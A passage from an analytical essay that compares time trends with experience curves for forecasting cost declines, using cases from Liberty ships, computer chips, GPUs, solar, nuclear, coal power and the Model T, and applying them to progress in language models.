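A 1945 study by Allan Searle found that rates of cost reduction varied more from yard to yard than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management mattered. Thompson and Rebecca Thornton later found that yards may have learned a good deal from one another, though the size of the effect depended on how they measured it. This affects whether an analyst should count one yard's output or the output of all yards. If hours per ship halve at a hypothetical yard that builds 100 ships, the learning rate is 10% measured against the yard's own output and 6% measured against all 2,458 ships.

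Earlier studies had also concluded that shipyards forgot quickly, which would make past output a poor guide to present skill. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives to control for changes in the mix of ships. He found that the shipyards forgot much more slowly, if at all. If he is right, a shipyard that pauses production stops improving but loses little or none of the skill it has already gained.

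### How much a surge can buy

The time trend's share of the cost decline depends on how fast cumulative production is growing, because a surge in production adds to the experience effect without changing the trend. In the labour data, cumulative production grew about 11-fold a year. If it had grown at half that logarithmic rate, the time trend would have accounted for about half of the progress instead of a third.

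By the same arithmetic, if cumulative production had grown at half its wartime rate, the monthly fall would have been about 4.4 instead of 6.6 for labour hours, and about 0.6 instead of 0.8 for both unit costs and contract prices. Doubling the growth of cumulative production therefore made costs fall between a third and a half faster, a substantial gain but well short of the doubling that a pure experience curve predicts.

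This calculation assumes that the time trend would have been the same without the surge, which may be wrong. The trend includes anything that improved all products together, such as ideas from other industries and wartime research, and federal research spending grew very fast. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer added the growth of total war spending to their equation, its effect was inconsistent and rarely significant, so there is little sign that the general mobilisation sped up improvement beyond the effect of each product's own output. They could not test the effect of research directly because they had no monthly research data for individual products.

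### Which conditions language models meet

Besides the outside demand, these estimates were possible because factories made much the same product over and over, in units that were easy to count. Boeing froze the basic B-17 design after 134 of the 6,981 it eventually built, and later versions differed mainly in their weapons. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer acknowledge that this stability limits what their results imply for modern products that go through successive designs.

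Language model designs change quickly. Holding a benchmark score constant restores some stability, but the model that reaches it is a new design each time.

Whether work on language models resembles repeated factory production depends on the activity. A developer trains a model once and then copies it at almost no cost, so training has no equivalent of the ten-thousandth jeep. Serving the model is much closer to factory work, because the same system produces trillions of tokens and engineers can track the cost of each one.

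Language models have the advantage of measurable units, since tokens, parameters and FLOP are all easy to count. But a token from a 2026 model may be worth far more than one from 2023, much as a later B-17 was a better aircraft than an early one.

Demand for language models has not surged for outside reasons. Investment in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT because the technology had impressed people, so progress led to more spending, a feedback that war orders removed. Growth in AI chip sales has since slowed, but sales have not fallen as arms orders did in 1945. A cut in AI spending caused by trouble elsewhere, such as a banking crisis, would be closer to the wartime case.

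## Computer chips: a time trend that held for decades and then split

The record for computer chips contains no shock like the wartime orders, but it spans more than fifty years and includes the trend known as Moore's law. It starts in November 1971 with the Intel 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB* that it had 2,300 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and a clock that ticked up to 740,000 times a second. Doubling every two years for forty years turns 2,300 transistors into 2.4 billion, and processors did contain billions by then.

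People often use "Moore's law" to mean much more than that count. Chips also became faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient, and for about three decades all of these measures improved together. Then the improvements slowed at different dates and by different amounts.

### Why smaller transistors were cheaper

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains the economics with an identity:

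cost per transistor = (processing cost per unit of silicon area) × (silicon area per transistor)

Every few years the industry introduced a new generation of manufacturing equipment, or node, that shrank the smallest printable feature by 30%. Transistors shrank in both length and width, so their area fell by half. Processing costs rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make many chips at once. Until the mid-1990s a new node arrived about every three years, which implies that the cost of a transistor fell 21% a year. Nodes then arrived every two years, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year.

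### Dennard scaling: voltage and heat

Smaller transistors were also faster, and for a long time the extra speed produced no extra heat. The rule behind this is Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Switching a transistor means filling and emptying a small store of electric charge, which takes roughly this much power:

power = C · V² · f

C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Under Dennard scaling, engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by 30%. The capacitance also falls 30%, and the transistor can switch about 40% faster. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its old power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip runs 40% faster and gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before. The energy of a single switch, C ·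 V², falls by about two thirds.

Dennard scaling broke down because chipmakers could not keep cutting the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt they take off the threshold. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), chipmakers found it hard to push the supply voltage below 1 volt, and the insulating layer under the gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Dennard himself changed the assumption in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), which projected the effects of further shrinking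 at a constant supply voltage.

At constant voltage, a smaller transistor that switches 40% faster uses as much power as the old one (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1). Since twice as many fit in the same area, heat per square millimetre doubles at every node. Even if the clock speed stays the same, heat per square millimetre rises 40%. The energy per switch falls only 30% per node, compared with two thirds when voltage also scales down. On a two-year cycle, that is 16% a year compared with 41%. These rates assume ideal scaling, which real designs only approximated.

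Clock speeds rose about 30% a year after the 4004, a total of about 5,000-fold, before stalling at around 4 billion ticks a second. Flamm dates the stall to 2003–4. The Shape of Code puts the end of Dennard scaling in 2007, when chipmakers redesigned the gate around a different insulating material.

### Processor speed after the clocks stalled

Flamm measured how quickly Intel desktop processors ran a standard set of programs. Scores on the non-numerical programs, such as video compression, rose about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% from 2000 to 2004 and 17% from 2005 to 2016. Growth therefore slowed before clock speeds stalled, and continued at a much lower rate afterwards.

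Engineers still made some progress by designing chips to do more work per clock tick and by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only if the software can divide up its work. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

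Heat also limited the number of cores that could run at the same time. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment. The constant-voltage arithmetic gives a similar figure. If heat per square millimetre rises 40% per node at a fixed clock speed, after two nodes a chip with a fixed power budget can run only half its transistors.

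### Cost per transistor

Flamm places a possible break in transistor costs at about 2012, but the evidence conflicts. Intel told shareholders its cost per transistor had fallen 14% to 18% a year between 2002 and 2012 and 22% a year over the next two years. Companies that design chips but pay contract manufacturers to make them, including Nvidia and AMD, complained that their costs had stopped falling at the 2012 node. Nvidia and AMD skipped that node for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. A Samsung manager said the cost per transistor had gone up again at that later node.

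Flamm doubts that Intel's figures are true measurements, because they show the area per transistor shrinking by exactly 38% at five nodes in a row. The two sides may also have counted different costs. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. The 2014 figure adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 100 million of them, but $270 if it makes one million. A transistor can therefore become cheaper for Intel and more expensive for a smaller company at the same node.

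Price declines slowed much more sharply than declines in Intel's reported costs. The official US price index for microprocessors, which adjusts for quality, fell about 50% a year in the late 1990s and 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. Another study found that Intel's quality-adjusted prices had kept falling at the old rate. Flamm attributes that result to variables missing from the study's model. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, and Intel's next node took about five years.

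### Memory

A chip that runs a language model has to hold the parameters in memory and read them for every token, so memory matters as much as arithmetic. The main type of memory is DRAM. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of a gigabyte fell about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, or tenfold every five years. Manufacturers first sold DRAM in 1970, so the earliest prices must be for older kinds of memory. From 2010 onwards the price fell only 15% a year in one dataset and 12% in another. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes 14 to 18 years.

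Flamm's indices show that a slowdown can last a decade without being a trend break (a lasting change in the rate of improvement). DRAM prices fell about 45% a year from 1974 to 1985, then 25% a year until 1990 and 17% a year until 1995. Over the next five years they fell 46% a year, although a forecaster in 1995 could easily have concluded that the old trend was over. Flamm attributes the slow decade to trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Asian chipmakers.

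The slowdown after 2010 looks more like a real break. A Korean index of DRAM export prices fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2% a year until 2016. Micron, one of the largest producers, told investors that it was reaching the limits of shrinking. Weaker competition may have contributed, since three companies had 80% to 90% of the market by 2011. Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. TechSpot's *Memory prices finally falling but RAM remain unaffordable* describes a steep rise since early 2025, set off by demand from AI.

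### Graphics chips and computing per dollar

Language models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. The models' main work, multiplying large tables of numbers, divides up so well that Amdahl's law has little effect. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, the dominant seller, released between 2007 and 2025.

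Peak speed for calculations on 16-bit numbers, the format treated as standard for AI, grew 62% a year. Among the best chips of each year, it grew 69% a year, slightly below the pace of Intel's processors in the late 1990s. Rated performance per watt for these top chips rose 55% a year, so energy per operation fell 36% a year, more than twice the rate expected from ideal scaling at constant voltage.

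Part of this gain came from changes that designers cannot repeat many times. Around 2016, Nvidia moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and added circuits specialised for AI, which together raised speed about tenfold. Without that jump, growth among the top chips would have been roughly 40% to 50% a year. Chips have since moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, leaving few bits to remove. The price of the best chips also rose 23% a year, and their rated power rose from 171 watts to 1,100.

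Speed per dollar therefore grew more slowly than speed, at 41% a year across all 102 chips. Memory capacity per dollar grew 9% a year, and memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a chip can read its memory for each dollar spent, grew 8% a year. When a language model's speed depends on reading its parameters from memory, buying a newer chip helps much less than the headline growth in speed implies.

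Computing per dollar shows no clear break so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year, for GPUs typical of machine-learning research. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and accounts for the number of bits. Performance per dollar also grew 49% a year between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much and is about 200 times as fast, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar.

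Growth varied widely around the average. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched from the H100 to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. An analyst with data only up to mid-2024 could have concluded that the trend had ended, a few months before its fastest stretch.

The timing also fits badly with an experience curve based on chip sales. Sales of computing power grew fastest in 2023, when performance per dollar barely improved, and more slowly afterwards, when performance per dollar jumped. This is weak evidence against the curve, since chips take years to design and any benefit from production could arrive late. Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips also include Nvidia's profit margin, which a chip shortage probably helped keep high.

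### When one measure stalls

The table puts the measures side by side. A minus sign means a fall in cost or energy.

| Measure | Yearly change before | Yearly change after | Date of break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area, from the timing of nodes | +41% | +15% (Intel) | 2014 |
| Clock speed | +30% | about 0 | 2003–4 |
| Energy per switch, ideal scaling | −41% | −16% | mid-2000s |
| Speed on ordinary programs | +58% | +17% | between 2000 and 2005 |
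| Cost per transistor | −20% to −30% | disputed | about 2012 |
| DRAM price per gigabyte | −36% (whole record) | −12% to −15% | about 2010 |
| GPU computing per dollar | +40% | +49% | none visible |

Clock speed is the clearest example of the risk in extrapolating a time trend. By 2003 the trend had more than thirty years of data, about twice what the hindcasts suggest is needed for reliable error bands. Another twenty years of 30% annual growth would have made chips about 190 times as fast as they were in 2003. The data gave little sign that voltage was nearing the limit of how far it could fall. Engineers who understood leakage current had a better basis for predicting future clock speeds than the trend line provided.

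Computing per dollar on GPUs showed no break over the same years. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem of choosing a measure in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, when they looked for a way to track progress in spacecraft. They give clock frequency as an example of a measure whose trend ends too early and the number of cores as one whose trend starts too late.

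Some stalls also result from companies' choices. The speed of Nvidia's top GPUs on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's on this measure, so physical limits don't explain the decline. Nvidia used the space on its chips for the low-precision arithmetic that AI customers wanted.

The trend for language models may already be splitting in a similar way, given the finding that factual recall per parameter has not improved while other scores have. A break or a steady trend on one benchmark would not show whether other abilities were still improving.

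### Eighteen times as many researchers

The steady doubling of transistor density required a growing amount of work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of chips as it did in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

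If the number of researchers rises 18-fold while the growth rate stays the same, each researcher contributes one eighteenth as much to it. A chart of density against date doesn't show this, because the rise in the number of researchers cancels the fall in what each one contributes.

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for AI research, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of how density would have grown without the extra researchers. An 18-fold rise in researchers over about four decades is about 7% a year, and a doubling of density every two years is about 35% a year in natural logarithms. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, steady growth requires β, the term for how much harder ideas become to find, to be about 0.07/0.35, or 0.2. Had the number of researchers stayed at its early-1970s level, density would have fallen below the time trend within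 the first decade, rising about 80-fold in twenty years instead of 1,000-fold, and about 800-fold in forty years instead of a million-fold.

The same figures imply an experience curve in research effort with an exponent of about 5, far above the largest exponent (0.91) among the products whose production grew quickly. As with the exponent for AI chip sales, this suggests that the count of researchers misses much of what drove progress, including computing power. Flamm notes that cheaper computers reduced the cost of the modelling and engineering behind the next generation of chips, so each researcher had better tools every year. The β of 0.2 reflects the growing difficulty of research after those tools had offset some of it.

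Flamm's history also suggests why the date predicted progress so well. In the early 1990s an American industry consortium, SEMATECH, sponsored a road map with target dates for new nodes. It later became an international plan covering equipment makers, material suppliers and chip manufacturers. Flamm credits this coordination with shortening the time between nodes from three years to two. Companies had reason to spend whatever it took to meet the target dates, which would make research effort follow the calendar. In that case density would stay on its trend only as long as the industry could afford the next increase in spending.

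### Calendar years or cumulative investment

In 2025–26, participants in an online forum discussing how to extend a trend in AI capability tried to compare the two explanations for chip progress. One argued that a forecaster in 1990 would have made bad predictions by modelling chip progress on investment instead of the date. The evidence was a chart, generated by the AI model Claude, in which the industry's revenue and investment fitted chip progress poorly. Cumulative investment fitted much better, but calendar years fitted slightly better still, on data that stopped around 2010. Delaying the effect of investment by three years made no important difference.

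This is very weak evidence. It covers one technology, and a small difference in fit between two smooth upward series does little to show which one drives progress. Dates have no measurement error, while estimates of worldwide chip investment have plenty, so the comparison would favor time even if investment were the real cause. Revenue is also partly a result of better chips.

Ending the data in 2010 also matters. The participant expected cumulative investment to fit later data better, but only because investment slowed in response to the end of Moore's law. That is a reasonable objection to using the later years, but excluding them leaves only years in which both series grew steadily, when Sahal's result implies that time and cumulative investment should fit about equally well.

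Another participant noticed that each successive doubling of cumulative investment had produced more progress than the last, although one would expect gains to shrink as the technology approached its limits. They suggested that better chips had helped to design better chips, which agrees with Flamm's account. If so, a plain experience curve would have underestimated progress, and the date might have fitted better only because growing difficulty and improving tools happened to cancel out. The forum comparison could not test the original claim, which concerned forecasts made in 1990. That would require fitting both models to data up to 1990 and scoring them on the next twenty years, but the chart showed fits to the whole period.

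## Solar panels, nuclear reactors, coal power and the Model T: where cost curves broke

The history of computer chips does not show whether time or cumulative investment drives progress, because both rose steadily for decades. Solar panels, nuclear reactors, coal power and the Model T provide a different kind of evidence, because each departed from its cost curve for reasons that historians and economists have studied. Solar panels stopped getting cheaper in the mid-2000s because an input ran short. Reactors became more expensive from about 1970 as builders and regulators kept changing designs and requirements. The cost of coal power reached a floor set by the price of coal. The Model T's cost curve ended when buyers wanted a different car.

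Neither the time trend nor the experience curve predicted any of these breaks. Their errors differed in size, depending mostly on whether production was surging or slowing at the time.

### Solar panels: a shortage of silicon

The price of solar modules, the panels without their mounting and wiring, fell from 25 euros per watt of capacity in 1980 to below 50 cents in 2014, or about 11% a year, according to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016). The price fell about 20% with each doubling of production, which matches the average that Lafond and colleagues cite from a review of earlier studies.

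The fall in solar panel costs paused in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers make most panels from highly purified silicon, which chipmakers also need, and demand for panels outgrew the silicon supply. McNerney and colleagues note that higher silicon prices raised the cost of solar cells in 2005 and 2006. Nagy and colleagues' solar data end in 2009, after several years of rising costs, and industry experts told them to expect the rise to be brief.

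The experts were right about modules. Silicon is a common element, and most of the cost of purified silicon comes from processing, so producers could end the shortage by building more plants. Germany's feed-in tariff for rooftop solar electricity fell from nearly 60 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 to below 14 in 2014, or about 14% a year over a decade that included the shortage. The government sets this tariff, so it follows costs only loosely.

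During the shortage, the experience curve would have been slightly less accurate than the time trend. If module prices stay flat for three years, a time trend with the historical rate of decline forecasts a price 30% too low. If a boom also lifts the growth of cumulative production from its usual 37% a year to 50%, an experience curve with a 20% learning rate forecasts a price 32% too low. The boom that strained the silicon supply also lowers the experience curve's forecast, because it raises cumulative production. Once silicon became cheap again, the extra production would have helped the experience curve, so the two methods perform about equally well over the whole decade.

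### The 2013 solar forecast

Nagy and colleagues used the time trend in data for 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from *residential* solar systems. They projected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical size of an error, not confidence limits, so a fair share of outcomes should fall outside them.

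Residential solar ended up at or above the top of the forecast range. By rough industry estimates, unsubsidised rooftop solar in the United States cost between 13 and 23 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, two to four times the central forecast. Large American plants at good sites did much better, reaching roughly 3 to 4 cents by 2020. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two thirds of the residential cost, which implies a forecast of 4 cents for large plants.

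So the forecast was about right, but for a different product from the one it described. Large plants and rooftop systems use similar panels, but a rooftop system also needs a salesperson, a permit and a crew to install a small number of panels on one house. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that these costs depend on local workers, rules and competition, and that they remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. As panels became cheap, these slower-falling costs came to make up most of the bill.

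The choice of time-trend method also mattered. The fitted line treated the recent rise in costs as temporary, so the forecast dropped sharply in its first year. A random walk with drift would have started from the higher 2009 cost and forecast a higher cost for 2020. That forecast would have been more accurate, but it would have wrongly treated the rise as lasting, since the silicon shortage did end.

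### Nuclear reactors: costs that rose with experience

American reactors became about ten times as expensive to build between the 1960s and the 2000s, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*. They blame a lack of standard designs, more expensive labour and materials, and stricter regulation, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Costs might have fallen with experience in a better-organised programme.

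France had such a programme. A single state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of nearly identical design under stable regulation. From the early 1970s, France built 58 pressurised water reactors, which supplied close to 80% of its electricity. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, calls the programme arguably the most successful nuclear expansion in any industrial country, but finds that its costs still rose.

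No one had published costs for individual French reactors, so Grubler inferred them. He had the programme's total construction spending for each year and the dates on which builders started and finished each reactor. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and then falls, and used this pattern to divide each year's total among the reactors under way. The result is an average cost per kilowatt of capacity, in 1998 francs:

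| Period | Cost per kilowatt | Yearly rise since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4,200 | |
| 1984 | 7,000 | 5% |
| 1990 | 10,000 | 6% |
| Last four reactors, mid-1990s | 14,500 | about 8% |

The last reactors therefore cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones. Grubler repeated the calculation with 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and the ratio was always between 3 and 4.2. Mean construction time also doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last.

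Grubler also plotted these costs against cumulative capacity, and found that the rise became much steeper after 30 gigawatts, in 1983. The break is far less noticeable when costs are plotted against time, as they rose 5% a year before 1984 and 6% a year afterwards. Construction was slowing, so each additional gigawatt took longer to add and costs had more time to rise.

In a rough hindcast, extending the previous decade's rising cost trend from 1984 would have predicted about 12,300 francs per kilowatt in 1995, against an actual figure of around 14,500. An experience curve fitted to the period up to 1983 would have predicted about 7,600 francs for the last reactors, roughly half their actual cost, because it would have spread a 58% rise over about four doublings of capacity, and only a little more than one doubling remained. The usual forms of both models assume that costs fall and would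 have done worse still.

In France, reactor requirements changed largely because the people building the reactors changed them. Grubler thinks improved safety played a small part. EDF wanted larger reactors, the equipment industry wanted more French components, and the atomic energy commission wanted its own French design. Engineers gradually abandoned a tested American model, and the final design was so new that earlier experience was of little use.

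### Did other countries learn?

In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) challenged the idea that reactors inevitably become more expensive, using figures newly released by the French national audit office. They agreed that reactors cost more by the end of the French expansion, but found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase and that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. This helps explain the French record, since overall costs can rise despite learning within each design if each new design starts at a higher cost.

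Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In a piece with the same title, the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three worked, identifies South Korea as the only country where costs fell continuously. South Korea began with large imported reactors and had a single company design, build and run them all.

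Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to almost every part of this. Grubler and his co-authors were defending their own earlier findings, but several of their points are strong:

- The study used overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction and so hide the cost of delays.
- The early American reactors whose costs fell were small demonstration plants, or plants sold at a fixed price in the mid-1960s, and say little about the much larger reactors that followed.
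- South Korea was the only country with falling costs in the modern era, and its figures came from its own nuclear utility without an independent audit.

The objection about interest is correct but does not change the French result much. If a builder spends evenly over the construction period and pays 5% interest, interest adds about 14% to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months and about 32% to one that takes 126. Leaving out interest would understate the French increase by around 15%, which is small compared with a 3.5-fold rise.

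The dispute over early reactors matters more, because it determines whether reactor costs ever followed a falling curve. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries fell rapidly until the late 1960s or the 1970s, then rose rapidly as construction stalled. If Koomey and colleagues are right to exclude the early plants, most of the decline disappears, and reactor costs rose almost from the start.

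China is better evidence that costs can be contained. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since, while the country built a fleet of 58 reactors. They credit Chinese-made components, some at half the price of imports, as well as steady regulation and cheap state finance. These are also overnight costs, but Chinese reactors typically take only five to six years to build, so interest would add relatively little.

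### Learning that stays in one place

If Korean and Chinese builders became more efficient while American builders did not, a worldwide count of reactors is the wrong measure of experience. Koomey and colleagues make this point by contrasting products built on site with products mass-produced in factories. A solar factory's experience can benefit buyers anywhere it ships its panels, while much of what a construction crew learns stays with the crew, the local suppliers and the regulator.

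Atouife and Jenkins calculated how much a cost forecast depends on which capacity is counted, using the example of electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen with electricity. The two main types are alkaline and PEM, which uses a membrane coated with platinum and iridium. At a learning rate of 20%, halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings of cumulative capacity, or 8.6 times the starting capacity. If PEM costs fall as the total capacity of all electrolysers grows, the starting capacity is about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline, and halving the cost requires about $60 billion of spending. If they fall only as PEM capacity grows, the starting capacity is about 1 gigawatt and halving the cost requires about $3 billion.

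The learning rate is the same in both versions, but the smaller starting point makes early progress look much easier because a new technology passes through its first few doublings quickly. The calculation does not show which count is right, and Atouife and Jenkins say that several counts can be defensible for the same technology.

Forecasts for nuclear fusion show the same uncertainty in a more extreme form. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) reports that an expert survey found learning rates of 8% to 20% feasible for fusion plants, although no commercial plant exists. For ordinary fission reactors, it cites historical rates of 2% to 15%, depending on the country and design, as well as negative rates. Ten doublings would leave cost at 82% of its starting level at a 2% rate, and at 11% at a 20% rate. An experience curve for a technology with no production record therefore depends mostly on what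 kind of product forecasters assume it will be.

### Coal power: a floor under the total

The cost of American coal power fell for much longer than the cost of reactors did. McNerney and colleagues reconstructed the cost of coal power from 1882 to 2006 by adding up fuel, capital, and operation and maintenance. After inflation, the total fell 90%, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to about 3 cents in 1970, then rose 57% by 2006.

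More than half of the long fall in costs came from thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. The first plants converted less than 3%. By the 1960s the average was about 33%, where it has stayed. Current designs have a theoretical limit of around 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by about 30%, to roughly 32%. Raising the average to 43% would reduce fuel costs by only 23%, whereas the earlier gains reduced them more than 10-fold.

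Once efficiency stopped improving, the cost of fuel depended mainly on the price of coal, which had no long-term trend over 130 years. McNerney and colleagues could not distinguish its movements from a random walk. They argue that this is expected of a widely traded commodity, because traders would bet on any predictable rise or fall in price until the pattern disappeared.

A floor of this kind slows progress gradually. Suppose fuel initially makes up half of a plant's cost and never gets cheaper, while everything else halves every ten years. The total falls 25% in the first decade, 17% in the second and 10% in the third. On a logarithmic chart, the line slowly flattens, and a forecaster looking only at the total might mistake the bend for noise for a long time. Tracking fuel and other costs separately would reveal the floor from the start.

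The floor explains why the old decline could not continue, but most of the later rise came from higher construction costs, which accounted for 87.5% of the increase between 1970 and 2006. Fuel accounted for none of it. New pollution rules were part of the reason. One study that McNerney and colleagues cite estimates that sulphur-removal equipment added about 15% to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers another 6%. Coal prices mattered more for a while, and between 1968 and 1978 they alone raised the cost of coal power by 64%. American coal power therefore had two breaks at about the same time, one from the floor under fuel costs and one from changing requirements for plants.

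An experience curve would have been less wrong here than the time trend. Costs fell about 3.3% a year from 1902 to 1970. Extending that trend to 2006 gives 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a fifth of the actual 4.9. An experience curve would have forecast a smaller fall, because utilities built few plants in the 1990s. Its forecast would still have been too low, since even assuming no change from 1970 gives a figure 36% below the actual cost.

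The construction data also favour experience over time. McNerney and colleagues had no plant costs for 1988 to 1999, which leaves a wide gap between the earlier and later costs when they are plotted against the date. The gap disappears when costs are plotted against the number or total capacity of plants built. Costs nearly stopped changing when building nearly stopped, as an experience curve implies. This is one episode in one industry, but few other data sets include a pause that long.

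### The Model T: the end of a product

Ford introduced the Model T in October 1908 and sold it for 19 years. *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025) shows that its inflation-adjusted price halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921. Ford built 10,607 cars in the first year and more than 15 million in total. McNerney and colleagues say its cost followed Wright's law quite well.

Much of the saving came from making one model at enormous scale. *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* (Potter, 2025) describes special-purpose machines far too expensive for a smaller manufacturer, and constant small changes to remove steps from production. The moving assembly line cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from 12.5 hours in 1913 to 93 minutes by April 1914.

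Some of the saving came from making a worse car. Invention & Technology's *Unplanned Obsolescence* reports that artificial leather replaced some of the real leather, painted steel replaced brass, and a less effective cooling system replaced the water pump. The chassis also became heavier, and the engine lost a little power. Measured by price per car, all these changes look like progress, much as careless welding looks like learning when measured by hours per Liberty ship.

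The machines that made the Model T cheap were hard to use for anything else. Nearly every other American car had an electric starter by 1916, but Ford did not offer one on the Model T until 1919 and did not make it standard until 1926. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1974 that companies generally become less able to change when they pursue the experience curve too single-mindedly. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Limits of the learning curve*, Ford's factories had become so specialised that changing to the next car, the Model A, took a year.

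Ford ended Model T production on 27 May 1927 without a replacement ready. The changeover took six months, according to WardsAuto, at a reported cost of $1 million a day. The cars that followed performed better and cost more.

The experience curve would have misled a forecaster in 1927 less than the time trend. The trend from 1909 to 1921 implied that the real price would halve every six years or so. But Ford had already built 15 million Model Ts, so six more years at 2 million a year would add less than one doubling of cumulative output. At a learning rate of 10% to 20%, the price would fall by only 9% to 17%. Neither forecast allows for the possibility that buyers would rather pay more for a better car.

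The Model T stopped being the car that people wanted to buy, but its cost curve did not fail, since no one knows what the twenty-millionth Model T would have cost. An analyst could restart the production count with the Model A, which would imply a high initial cost and a fast fall, or count every Ford together, which would imply almost no change. Nothing in the data from before 1927 indicates which count is right.

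### Which forecast missed by more

The table lists the kind of break in each case and which model would have been less wrong. The judgements for reactors, coal and the Model T come from the rough calculations above.

| Case | Kind of break | What happened to the trend | Less wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, mid-2000s | Input shortage | Paused, then resumed | Time trend during the pause, by a little |
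| French reactors, 1970s to 1990s | Changing requirements | Cost rose steadily | Time trend, if fitted to the rise |
| American coal power after 1970 | A component that does not improve | Decline ended, then cost rose | Experience curve |
| Model T, 1927 | Change in what counts as the product | Product withdrawn | Experience curve |

Production growth explains most of this pattern. The experience curve's error is larger when costs break from their trend during a production boom than when cumulative production has almost stopped growing. Rising costs complicate the French case, where the curve missed because reactors kept getting more expensive each year while new capacity slowed.

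These four cases are not a fair sample, because researchers remember them for having broken, and two of them could be classified as more than one kind of break. Rooftop solar reached a floor set by installation costs after its input shortage ended, and coal plants had to meet new pollution rules. When a trend flattens, a forecaster has to decide which kind of break it is, because it makes sense to wait out a shortage but to lower the forecast if costs have reached a floor.

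Progress in language models could be disrupted in any of these ways. The rise in memory prices since early 2025 resembles the silicon shortage. Clock speed was limited by how low transistor voltage could go, and models may be similarly limited by how many facts they can recall per parameter. Developers also change what they want from a model, as car buyers changed what they wanted from a car in the 1920s. Because spending on AI is still growing quickly, an input shortage now would probably cause larger errors in forecasts from the experience curve than in those from the time trend.

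## Capability per parameter: the "densing law"

Newer language models need fewer parameters to reach a given score, which is the counterpart of a falling unit cost. Xiao and colleagues call this the densing law because newer models seem to pack more capability into each parameter.

### How the method works

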